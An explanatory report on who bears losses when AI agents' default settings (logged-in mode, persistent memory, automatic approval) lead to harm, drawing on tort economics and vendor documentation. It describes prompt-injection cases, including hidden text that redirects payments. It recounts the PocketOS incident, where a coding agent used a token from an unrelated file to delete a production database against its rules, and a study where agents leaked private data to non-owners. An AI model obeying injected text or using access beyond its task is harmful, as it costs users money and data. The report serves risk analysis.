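# Secure defaults and liability allocation between AI agent vendors and deploying organizations

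## AI agents, their vendors, the organizations that use them, and default settings

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending mail, buying goods or editing files, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. The vendor is the company that sells or supplies the agent, and the deploying organization is the business or public body that uses it. Vendors deliver agents with many default settings, which apply unless someone changes them. These include whether the agent remembers past sessions and whether it acts inside the accounts its user has open. If a default that the vendor chose and the customer never changed leads to a loss, the cost may fall on the vendor, the deploying organization, an insurer or the person harmed. Courts in the United States and the United Kingdom have decided very few cases about harm from AI, so lawyers there mostly reason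 from older law on contracts, accidents and defective goods.

Suppose an accounting firm with a dozen staff buys an agent that works in a web browser. By default, the agent uses whatever accounts the employee is signed in to, and nobody at the firm looks at the setting. An employee asks the agent to collect some supplier invoices. One of the web pages it opens contains hidden text from a fraudster, and the agent follows that text as if the employee had typed it. It changes a supplier's bank details in the firm's payment system, so the next £40,000 the firm pays that supplier goes to the fraudster. It also sends out a client's tax file, which the fraudster uses to take £15,000 from the client. The firm has a contract with the vendor, but the client has probably never heard of the vendor.

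### What an agent is made of

AI agents have no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organizations that want to deploy them. Their common feature is that they plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. An agent is built around a language model, which works from written instructions and sometimes from a memory of earlier interactions. It differs from a chatbot mainly in its tools, the connections through which it can write to a database, control a device or make a payment.

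IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent has permission to take. An agent that can write to a customer database has a larger action-space than one that can only read it, and an agent with a browser and a computer can do nearly anything a person could do with them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself when and how to act. It ranges from needing human approval for every step to finishing the job alone, after which someone may audit the work. A vendor's defaults affect both, since they determine which accounts the agent can reach on the first day and whether it asks before paying a bill.

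### The chain of parties

Five parties matter when an agent causes a loss:

- The model developer trains the AI model on which the agent runs.
- The vendor sells or supplies the agent and chooses its defaults. It may or may not have trained the model.
- The deploying organization puts the agent to work. In the example this is the accounting firm.
- The employee gives the agent its tasks, on the organization's behalf.
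- The outsider suffers harm from the agent and has no contract with the vendor. In the example this is the client.

Only a human or an organization can be held liable for what an AI agent does. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, expects that courts will not treat agents as legal persons, since software cannot pay damages or appear in court. English law does not treat them as legal persons either.

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the EU AI Act's terms for these parties. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Vendors are therefore usually providers, and deploying organizations are deployers. The Act assigns regulatory duties according to these labels, which do not by themselves determine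 who compensates whom.

One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also supplies Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, so it is both model developer and vendor for Atlas. The AI Act allows for this by defining a "downstream provider" as a company that builds a model into a system, whether the model is its own or another company's.

A deploying organization that builds its own agent is also the vendor, so it has no separate seller to blame for the defaults. Building software in-house is already common. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it internally with AI coding tools.

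### Defaults, memory and logged-in mode

Persistent memory is information that the agent keeps from one session and uses in later ones. In logged-in mode, the agent acts with the employee's existing login sessions and credentials, so a website that recognizes the employee will treat the agent as the employee. In logged-out mode, the agent has neither.

Atlas has versions of both settings. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that the agent can use sites where the user is already signed in and can draw on "browser memories" of previously visited sites if the user has enabled them. In logged-out mode, the agent does not use existing cookies, the small files that sites use to recognize returning visitors, and does not log in to any account without specific approval. OpenAI says this mode lowers the risk of an attacker accessing the user's data or acting as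 the user. Some limits apply in both modes. For example, the agent cannot download files or install extensions, and it pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user is watching.

OpenAI is referring to prompt injection, in which an agent reads text from an outside source as data but follows it as an instruction. The hidden text in the accounting example was a prompt injection. *ChatGPT agent*, another OpenAI help page, describes an agent that, while doing research, encounters a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile website. The setting matters, even though the attacker is at fault, because an agent that is signed out of Gmail can't fetch the code.

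Vendors sometimes set different defaults for different customers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, the Atlas browser is on by default for Business customers, while Enterprise customers have to contact their account team about access. The same guidance recommends a careful pilot with a small group, non-sensitive test data and no credentials for live systems, and describes Atlas as an early-access product that OpenAI's main security attestations do not yet cover. A Business customer that did nothing would have had the browser switched on for its staff without such a pilot. The guidance does not show that anyone was harmed, but the default conflicts with OpenAI's own advice, and after a loss the customer would cite the default and OpenAI would cite the advice.

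A default differs from a model's mistake in a way that matters for liability, because someone at the vendor chose it. The vendor decides that the agent will start in logged-in mode, and that decision goes out to every customer at once, whereas nobody there decides in advance that the agent will misread an invoice. An injured party can therefore criticize a specific human choice. The vendor can reply that the customer could have changed the setting, perhaps in a minute, and knew far more than the vendor did about which of its accounts were sensitive.

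### The organization's own loss and an outsider's loss

The accounting firm's £40,000 and the client's £15,000 came from the same default and the same hidden text, but different law applies to each.

The firm's loss is first a matter for its contract with the vendor. The terms will usually settle whether the vendor promised anything about security and how much it must pay if it broke the promise. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026, examines how existing English law deals with unintended AI harm. Whittaker, who served on the expert group that supported the drafting, summarizes its conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Contract will generally be the main way of allocating liability within the supply chain, and the parties are free to divide the risk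 and limit their liability. The statement carries weight among English lawyers but does not bind courts, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out when the draft appeared.

The client, unlike the accounting firm, never agreed to the vendor's terms. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that contracts between businesses and vendors do not bind consumers, so a clause limiting the vendor's liability to the accounting firm does not limit the client's claim. The client usually cannot enforce any promise in that contract either. To claim against the vendor, the client needs to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, under which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay compensation.

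Most claims of this kind would be for negligence, which is carelessness that the law treats as a wrong. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the UK statement, a claimant in England must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss.

Liability along the supply chain depends partly on what each party could foresee. In Whittaker's summary, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not, at least for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. A&O Shearman give the example of software that helps radiologists read scans, whose developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software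 was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. A model developer can more plausibly argue that its product has thousands of uses and that it had no particular patient in mind. An agent for general office work is broader than a scan reader and narrower than a model, so it is hard to tell from these examples whether its vendor would be liable. The vendor would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm if the default was more specific and the attack better known.

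Strict liability, by contrast, does not depend on proof of carelessness. It matters here mainly in product liability, where a claimant may succeed by proving that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm. English law offers little strict liability protection to people harmed by an office agent. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but A&O Shearman report that it will generally apply only where the AI forms part of a physical product, such as an autonomous vehicle, and causes death, injury or damage to private property. A browser agent is pure software, and the Law Commission, which reviews English law for reform, has said that it will look at whether the Act should cover such software.

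There is a further obstacle for the client. Agents that handle mail and payments mostly cost people money and leave their bodies and belongings intact, and tort law is cautious about losses of that sort. Under the economic loss rule in the United States, a claimant usually cannot recover a purely financial loss in tort and has to rely on a contract. English courts also usually want a contract or some special relationship between the parties. The client of the accounting firm has a contract with the firm and none with the vendor, so the firm is the easier target, whoever chose the default. (Data protection law may give the client a separate claim over the tax file; Lavy and colleagues left that field out of their statement.)

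If the firm compensates the client, it will want to recover the loss from the vendor, but it may not be able to. A&O Shearman use the term "squeezed middle" for a company in an AI supply chain that can neither fully disclaim liability to the people it serves nor pass that liability up to its own suppliers. Their example is an application developer caught between its customers and the model developer, but a deploying organization can be in the same position.

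A single failure often causes the deploying organization a loss of its own and also leads to claims by outsiders. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a hypothetical retailer whose AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a best-selling product. The retailer loses millions in sales, and shareholders then allege that it made inaccurate disclosures to the market. Its contract with the AI supplier might cover the lost sales but not the shareholders' claim, or it might exclude both.

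### Four ways of assigning the cost

Contract and tort are two of the four ways of determining who bears a cost. In a contract, the vendor and the customer agree in advance on promises, limits and payments. Courts apply tort and product liability law afterwards, and can apply it to people who never agreed to a contract.

The third is regulation. A statute puts duties on vendors or deploying organizations, and a regulator can penalize those who neglect them. Fines go to the state, so the person harmed needs another route to compensation. The fourth is insurance. An insurer takes on a possible cost in return for a premium, and a policy may cover the organization's own losses, claims by outsiders, or both. If none of the four applies, whoever suffered the loss bears it.

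### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Large companies now use agents in ordinary business. In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials in at least one business function. That was up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations.

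Agent use within each company is still patchy. Only 12 percent of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, the function where IDM report the highest share. Official British figures, which cover all AI rather than just agents, show a similar pattern. The Office for National Statistics reported that around 35 percent of UK businesses with ten or more employees used some AI in June 2026, up from around 12 percent in September 2023.

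Over the same months, US officials have proposed relying on liability instead of new safety rules. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the creators of AI should be "liable for what they build and generate". He also ruled out a government "liability shield" for AI laboratories, according to Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

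"Creators" plainly includes the model developer and probably the vendor. It leaves open what the deploying organization owes, even though an agent's behaviour depends on that organization as well as on the companies that built it. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland (2026) that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. Meanwhile, banks, retailers and airlines are deploying agents.

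## Listing the settings that can cause a loss

Before anyone can argue over who answers for a default, someone has to know that it exists. An organization can find out by making an inventory of the agent's settings and recording five things about each:

- what the setting allows the agent to do
- how it ships, that is, its default
- who can change it (the vendor, an administrator or each employee)
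- whether a choice sticks, so that an option picked for one task carries over to the next
- the worst loss it permits

The accounting firm's entry for logged-in mode would run roughly as follows. The setting lets the agent use every site the employee is signed in to. It is on by default, each employee can change it, and their choice persists. The worst loss is whatever the employee could pay out or disclose before somebody noticed. The fraudster took £40,000, but if the employee's account can release £250,000 in a day, the firm should record at least £250,000. The vendor's documentation can usually supply everything except the worst loss, which the firm has to work out itself because it depends on what each login gives access to.

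### How each setting leads to harm

An agent with persistent memory may store a planted instruction and follow it days later, during an unrelated task. Without memory, the instruction can influence the agent only until the session ends. Such instructions can enter through a website, an uploaded file or a connected service such as a shared drive, according to *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser*, an analysis by security company researchers at Zenity Labs.

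Logged-in mode increases the possible damage, since the agent can do whatever the employee can, including sending mail, opening files and moving money. It also gives attackers more ways in, because anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to an agent that reads the inbox.

Broad credentials cause a similar problem outside the browser. A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves to a computer system that its holder has permission. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Many credentials give access to more than the task requires. An agent that can read the files on a computer can also find the credentials stored there, even if nobody gave them to it.

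Letting an agent act without approval removes a person's chance to catch a mistake beforehand, which can cause a loss even when there is no attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were live and erased the working site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and later wrote about relying too much on the agent by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

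### Atlas at its launch

OpenAI launched the Atlas browser in October 2025 with agent mode off. ChatGPT could read the page a user had open and answer questions about it, but could not click or type until the user turned agent mode on. Zenity Labs welcomed this and contrasted it with Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. At that time, Comet let the model determine when to start acting, and users could tell that it had started only from the reasoning shown on the screen. In an inventory, the "who can change it" entry would have named the user for Atlas's agent mode and nobody for Comet's equivalent.

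Users who turned on agent mode chose between logged in and logged out, and Atlas made whichever they chose first the default for every later agent task. Zenity Labs expected that someone who picked logged in without thinking would run nearly all their agent tasks that way. The prediction is plausible, but Zenity Labs did not measure what users did. It's harder to say whose default this was, because the employee picked the option, perhaps for one harmless errand, and OpenAI designed the browser to keep it.

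Atlas could draw on browser memories, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) stressed were optional, and on memories that ChatGPT had saved in ordinary chats on any device. To test the security risk, Zenity Labs planted a memory in a normal ChatGPT session, confirmed that Atlas could read it, and asked Atlas a harmless question. The reply reflected the planted memory. The test stopped well short of a theft, but it showed that text could pass from ChatGPT to Atlas, so an employee who left browser memories off could still have brought a planted instruction into the browser.

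OpenAI advised users almost immediately on when to use each mode. In a post reproduced in Willison (2025), *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, recommended logged-out mode for any task that does not need the user's accounts. He said logged-in mode suited narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and was riskier for a vague request to review the user's emails and do whatever they called for.

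This advice depends on the task, but the setting carried over from one task to the next. An employee who correctly chose logged-in mode for the shopping cart would start the next task, perhaps a search of unfamiliar websites, in the same mode unless they remembered to switch back. Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, objected that leaving security decisions to end users was unfair to almost all of them. He also tested the safeguard meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. It did not trigger on the code-hosting site GitHub or on an online bank. Those were two quick trials by one person, but they are a good reason for an organization to test a safeguard before relying on it in the inventory.

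Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a more systematic test, in which the company trained a language model to attack its own browser agent. The attacking model proposed a piece of hostile text, a simulator returned a record of how the agent would respond, and the attacker revised the text and tried again. The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, an email planted in a user's inbox contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

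OpenAI used these attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it sent to all Atlas users. It still concluded that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'", and repeated its advice to limit logged-in access. The attacking model could see the agent's private reasoning, an advantage real criminals lack, so its successes don't indicate how often Atlas users would have encountered such attacks. OpenAI's conclusion matters more for the inventory than the attack rate does, because better training makes successful attacks rarer, but the size of the resulting loss still depends on what the agent can access.

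### Why the combination is worse

Suppose an employee at the accounting firm follows OpenAI's advice exactly. Each month, the agent does 190 research tasks on the open web in logged-out mode and 10 tasks in the payment system in logged-in mode. If the agent has no memory, hostile text can make it move money only if it reads the text during one of those 10 tasks, on a site that the firm presumably trusts. If both modes share a memory, the agent can pick up the text during any of the 200 tasks and follow it the next time it opens the payment system, which undoes the employee's separation of risky reading from payment access.

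Each setting would be less risky alone. A planted memory can distort the answers of an agent that never logs in, but that agent cannot reach the payment system. A logged-in agent with no lasting memory is at risk mainly while it is processing the hostile text. Removing approval makes both cases worse, because a payment then goes through without anyone seeing the changed bank details. A browser agent can also send information to almost any address on the internet, so Zenity Labs advised assuming that once an attacker controls the agent, the data it could see has leaked. An inventory that lists each setting separately will miss these effects unless it also gives the worst loss possible under the firm's own combination of settings.

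### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The founder, Crane, described the event in detail a day later. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

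The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave full access to the account, including permission to delete data. One command deleted the database in nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

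The most recent backup that PocketOS could then recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Railway later recovered the database in full, so the lasting harm was the disruption and the cost of the repair work. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. Both companies had a reputation to protect, but on either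 account, a customer who took the easiest path got a token that could delete everything.

Abdelwahab also described two different defaults for deleting a volume on Railway. A person who used the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the volume at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both routes.

An inventory of Cursor's settings alone would have missed the danger, since the broad token and the instant deletion both belonged to Railway. The list therefore has to include the credentials an agent could find, as well as those it is supposed to use. It should also give little credit to written instructions. PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own system instructions both told the agent to avoid destructive actions, by Crane's account, and it deleted the volume anyway. (Crane made much of the agent's written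 "confession" to breaking these rules. A language model will produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true, so this is weak evidence of the cause.)

### Agents with memory and accounts in a laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately combined several of the risky settings. They built agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and gave them persistent memory, email accounts, Discord access and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, and much of the trouble came from people other than the owner.

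One researcher with no authority over an agent claimed to be in a hurry and asked it for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and provided the full text of nine messages when asked. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number that the team had planted in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the Social Security number, a bank account and medical details.

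In the third case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told it a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it eventually offered to reset the entire email account. The researcher approved, and approved again when the agent double-checked. The agent then wiped its local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand, but the message remained in the online mailbox. The agent had paused for approval before a drastic step, as a cautious default would require, but took the approval from the wrong person. An inventory should therefore record whom the agent asks for approval as well as whether it asks.

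Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often. They also chose a permissive configuration, with no restrictions on the agents' tools, so an office product with tighter controls may do better. By default, OpenClaw on a personal computer has access to all of the machine's files, credentials and services, so the worst possible loss depends a good deal on where someone installs it. The team avoided this exposure by running each agent on a separate machine.

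### How current agents ship

OpenAI has withdrawn both Atlas and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. The replacements for both products handle logins differently.

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the new cloud browser runs on a remote computer and cannot use the logins in the employee's own browser, so the employee signs in to each site when a task needs it. By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting a new site and before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment, such as a payment. This is more cautious than one switch covering every account, but access to each site still carries over to later tasks until the sign-in expires.

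OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. The fraud at the accounting firm began with one such update, a change to a supplier's bank details. It's unclear whether the agent would treat that edit as a financial commitment and ask first. The firm could test this in a few minutes with a dummy supplier.

The ChatGPT desktop app also has a built-in browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes it as separate from the user's Chrome profile, and directs people who need their existing logins to a Chrome extension for Codex, the company's coding agent. According to OpenAI, that extension can use saved memories while it works in Chrome if the Codex memory setting is on, which again combines memory with existing logins. On the Business plan, members can turn off ChatGPT's memory for themselves, and workspace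 owners can turn it off for everyone, which deletes what it has saved.

Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, offers a similar pair of browsers. One is built into the Claude desktop app and starts without the user's logins, while the other is the user's own Chrome, reached through an extension, where the user's accounts are already logged in. Anthropic turns both on by default for business customers, but employees need the extension installed to use the second.

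The separate browser can still end up with the user's existing logins. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, the app offers to import them when the browser first opens, with every site selected by default. It labels banking and email sites and lists them first, presumably so that people notice them, but an employee who clicks straight through imports them all. Anthropic strongly advises against using either browser for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. The default conflicts with this advice, much as it did with Atlas for Business customers.

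The Cowork panel in Chrome starts in a mode called "Automatically approve". According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, software in this mode checks each action for safety, and the agent pauses for the user only when needed. Every mode prohibits some actions, including purchases, financial transactions and permanent deletions. These prohibitions would considerably reduce the worst possible loss if they always held. But the same list prohibits the agent from following instructions in emails or web content, which is how prompt injection works, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards cannot eliminate that risk. A cautious organization would therefore lower its estimate of the chance of a loss, but not its estimate of the worst case. As a firmer control, Anthropic recommends that administrators start with a short list of approved sites and extend it over time.

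Defaults can also change after an organization has recorded them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* listed memory as off for business plans until an owner turned it on. By November, Anthropic had revised the rule. Memory is now on by default for each member in most organizations created since October 31. In older organizations, it is off for each member until that member turns it on. Two firms on the same plan can therefore have opposite defaults, depending on when they signed up.

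The table lists the defaults of the two vendors' current agents. The entries for OpenAI's desktop browser and Anthropic's approval mode date from July and August 2026, and the others from November.

| Setting | Consumer plans | Business plans | Who can change it | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cloud browser | Asks before each new site; unavailable on Free and Go | Same prompt; workspace permissions may limit availability | User | Sign-ins, until they expire or the user clears them |
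| OpenAI: desktop browser | Asks before each new site | Same prompt; workspace settings may limit features | User | Permission for sites already allowed |
| Anthropic: built-in browser | Available on Pro, Max and Ultra | On | Owner, for the whole organization | Logins, into later sessions |
| Anthropic: import of existing logins | Offered at first use, every site selected | Same offer, unless an owner blocks it | Owner; user, site by site | Imported logins, even if an owner later blocks imports |
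| Anthropic: Claude in Chrome | Available on paid plans, once installed | On, once installed | Owner, for the whole organization | All logins in the user's Chrome |
| Anthropic: approval in the Cowork panel | Automatic | Automatic | User | The last mode chosen |
| Anthropic: memory | On | On for members of most newer organizations, off in older ones | Member; owner can turn it off for everyone | Stored entries, until someone deletes them or a retention limit applies |

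Both vendors give some customers in regulated fields stricter default settings. In organizations that have enabled Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, both browsers and login import stay off until an owner turns them on, and memory is off by default. OpenAI disables its newer form of memory by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces. An accounting firm would normally get the ordinary defaults, even though it holds tax files and bank details.

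The inventory should also record what happens when someone turns a setting off. In August 2026, an owner who turned off Claude's memory for an organization permanently deleted every stored entry. Under the November rules, the entries remain, and Claude can use them again if an owner turns memory back on. Members cannot view or delete entries in their settings while memory is off, and deleting the conversation that produced an entry does not remove it. An administrator who suspected a planted instruction and turned memory off for a week would have deleted the instruction in August, but under the November rules it would still be there when memory came back on.

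## Working out who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Several parties can usually prevent the losses in such an inventory. At the accounting firm, the vendor could have shipped the agent in logged-out mode, the employee could have switched to that mode before opening unfamiliar web pages, and the firm could have phoned the supplier before paying into a new bank account. Economists who study accidents compare the costs of such precautions, then look for a legal rule that leads someone to take the cheapest ones.

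### The cheapest cost avoider and the Hand formula

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to minimize the costs of accidents and their prevention, of spreading the risk, and of running the legal system. He preferred strict liability to fault-based liability, partly because it would cost less to administer.

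It is often unclear who the cheapest cost avoider is, so Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, proposed placing the cost in such cases on whoever can most cheaply persuade that party to act. For default settings, this will often be the vendor. A vendor that wrongly bears a loss can change its price, terms or software for all its customers at once, but if the customers wrongly bear it, each would have to approach the vendor separately.

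Judge Learned Hand's formula has a narrower purpose, which is to decide whether one particular party was careless. A party should take a precaution when its burden B is less than the probability P of the accident multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

*United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor after two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours without an excuse.

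Hand applied the formula to the barge's owner, the injured party. The owner could recover the collision damage in full, because an attendant on board could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose. But two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had been aboard to notice the leak, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

The accounting firm's £40,000 loss can be divided similarly. The firm may have had no practical way to stop the hidden text from changing the supplier's bank details, but phoning the supplier before the next payment would have prevented the loss.

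Suppose a risky setting gives each customer a 2 percent chance per year of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $1,000. A customer that can turn the setting off for $300, counting staff time and inconvenience, is careless by Hand's test if it doesn't. The vendor may be careless too, if it could have shipped the product with the setting off for less than the losses prevented. To choose between them, we need to compare what prevention would have cost each of them.

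### Ten thousand customers and one default

A hypothetical vendor has 10,000 such customers, and 80 percent of them keep the default setting. If the setting is on by default, 8,000 customers leave it on and the other 2,000 spend $300 each turning it off. If it is off by default, the vendor spends $0.5m changing the default and customers lose an average of $40 each in convenience. The 2,000 customers that change the default then turn the setting on, and each takes on the expected loss of $1,000.

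| Annual cost | Setting ships on | Setting ships off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $8.0m | $2.0m |
| Customers' cost of turning it off | $0.6m | none |
| Vendor's cost | none | $0.5m |
| Customers' lost convenience | none | $0.4m |
| Total | $8.6m | $2.9m |

The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider here. Its precaution costs $90 per customer, counting the lost convenience, against $300 for a customer acting alone. Even if all 10,000 customers turned the setting off themselves, it would cost $3.0m in total, slightly more than the safe default would cost with 2,000 customers overriding it.

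The safe default saves less as the setting becomes more useful, and it saves nothing once lost convenience averages $610 per customer, which brings its total cost to $8.6m. More customers would probably turn on a feature that useful, so the 20 percent figure would no longer hold. The result depends less on the share of customers that keep the default. With the other figures unchanged, shipping with the setting off is cheaper as long as that share is above about 46 percent.

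A vendor that pays for none of these losses saves $0.5m by shipping the setting on. If it has to pay for all of them, it will ship the setting off, because that costs it $2.5m ($0.5m plus $2.0m in compensation) instead of $8.0m. Full vendor liability therefore gives the vendor a reason to choose the safer default, but it also changes what customers do.

### Accidents that both sides can help prevent

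The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard analysis of accidents in which the injurer and the victim can both take care. J. P. Brown first proved its main results in 1973. In the model, x is the injurer's spending on care, y is the victim's, p(x, y) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm. The aim is to minimize the total:

x + y + p(x, y)h

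If the vendor must always pay for the loss, h, it will choose the right level of care, x, for whatever its customers do. But a fully compensated customer bears only the cost of its own care, y, which it can reduce to zero by taking none.

Suppose the setting is off by default and a customer would gain $200 a year in convenience by turning it on. If the vendor will cover the expected $1,000 loss, the customer turns it on, and the two together are $800 worse off. If 5,000 customers turned it on instead of 2,000, expected losses would rise from $2.0m to $5.0m.

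A defence of contributory negligence corrects this by freeing the vendor from paying when the customer took less care than the law expects. Customers then take care to keep their right to compensation, so the customer with $200 to gain would leave the setting off. Because careful customers can still claim, the vendor expects to pay for the accidents that still happen, and so it takes care too. Shavell reports that the only equilibrium under this rule is for both sides to choose the best level of care.

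In the model, an ordinary negligence rule, under which the vendor pays only if it was careless, also leads both sides to take proper care. So does comparative negligence, under which a careless vendor pays only part of the loss if the customer was careless too.

The model's result depends on courts holding each party to the standard that minimizes their combined cost. In the example, that standard requires the vendor to ship with the setting off and doesn't require customers to look for it. A customer that leaves a risky setting on is careless if judged alone, because $300 is less than $1,000. But if that defeated its claim, the vendor could ship with the setting on, save $0.5m and pay almost nobody. The defence should therefore apply to a customer that turned the setting on without good reason, but not to one that left the vendor's default unchanged.

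Courts can also wrongly find a party negligent. According to Shavell, uncertainty about the standard can lead parties to take excessive care to guard against this. A vendor might, for example, make its agent ask permission for every click.

Taking care is also different from doing the risky thing less often. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of a power lawn mower. If the seller pays for accidents unless the owner was careless, the owner will mow carefully but has no reason to mow less often. An accounting firm could likewise take every reasonable precaution with each logged-in task and still run 500 a month when 50 would be enough.

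A negligence rule has a different weakness. A vendor that has taken proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still occur, so its price does not include their cost, and customers who underestimate the danger will buy too much. Shavell concludes that no liability rule is fully efficient when customers misjudge the risk of a durable product and also decide how often to use it. A vendor that charges by the task could reduce the problem by charging more for logged-in tasks, since heavy users would then pay for more of the risk they create.

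### Why the parties cannot simply bargain

None of these rules would matter much if the parties could bargain freely. Coase (1960) illustrates this in *The Problem of Social Cost* with a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in compensation. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd kept at two, so keeping the third steer means giving up that payment. The herd is the same size either way, but the law determines which neighbour ends up richer.

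The same reasoning applies to the risky setting. If the vendor is liable, it ships the product with the setting turned off. If it isn't liable, its 10,000 customers could each pay it $50 to do the same. That would cover the vendor's $0.5m cost and save each customer from either spending $300 to turn the setting off itself or bearing an expected loss of $1,000.

Coase thought real markets worked less smoothly than this. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it, and this often costs more than the bargain is worth. Calabresi and Melamed add that bargaining corrects every mistake only if the parties also have perfect knowledge. Bargaining over AI agents fails to meet several of these conditions.

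Buyers cannot easily tell how secure an agent is. Shavell (1980) describes restaurants whose customers know the average risk of food poisoning but not the risk at any one restaurant. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more, because customers cannot see the difference, so no restaurant spends enough. Similarly, OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved informs buyers about the risk of browser agents in general but does not help them choose between two vendors. Shavell argues that in such a market, courts should not let sellers escape liability by claiming that customers accepted the risk.

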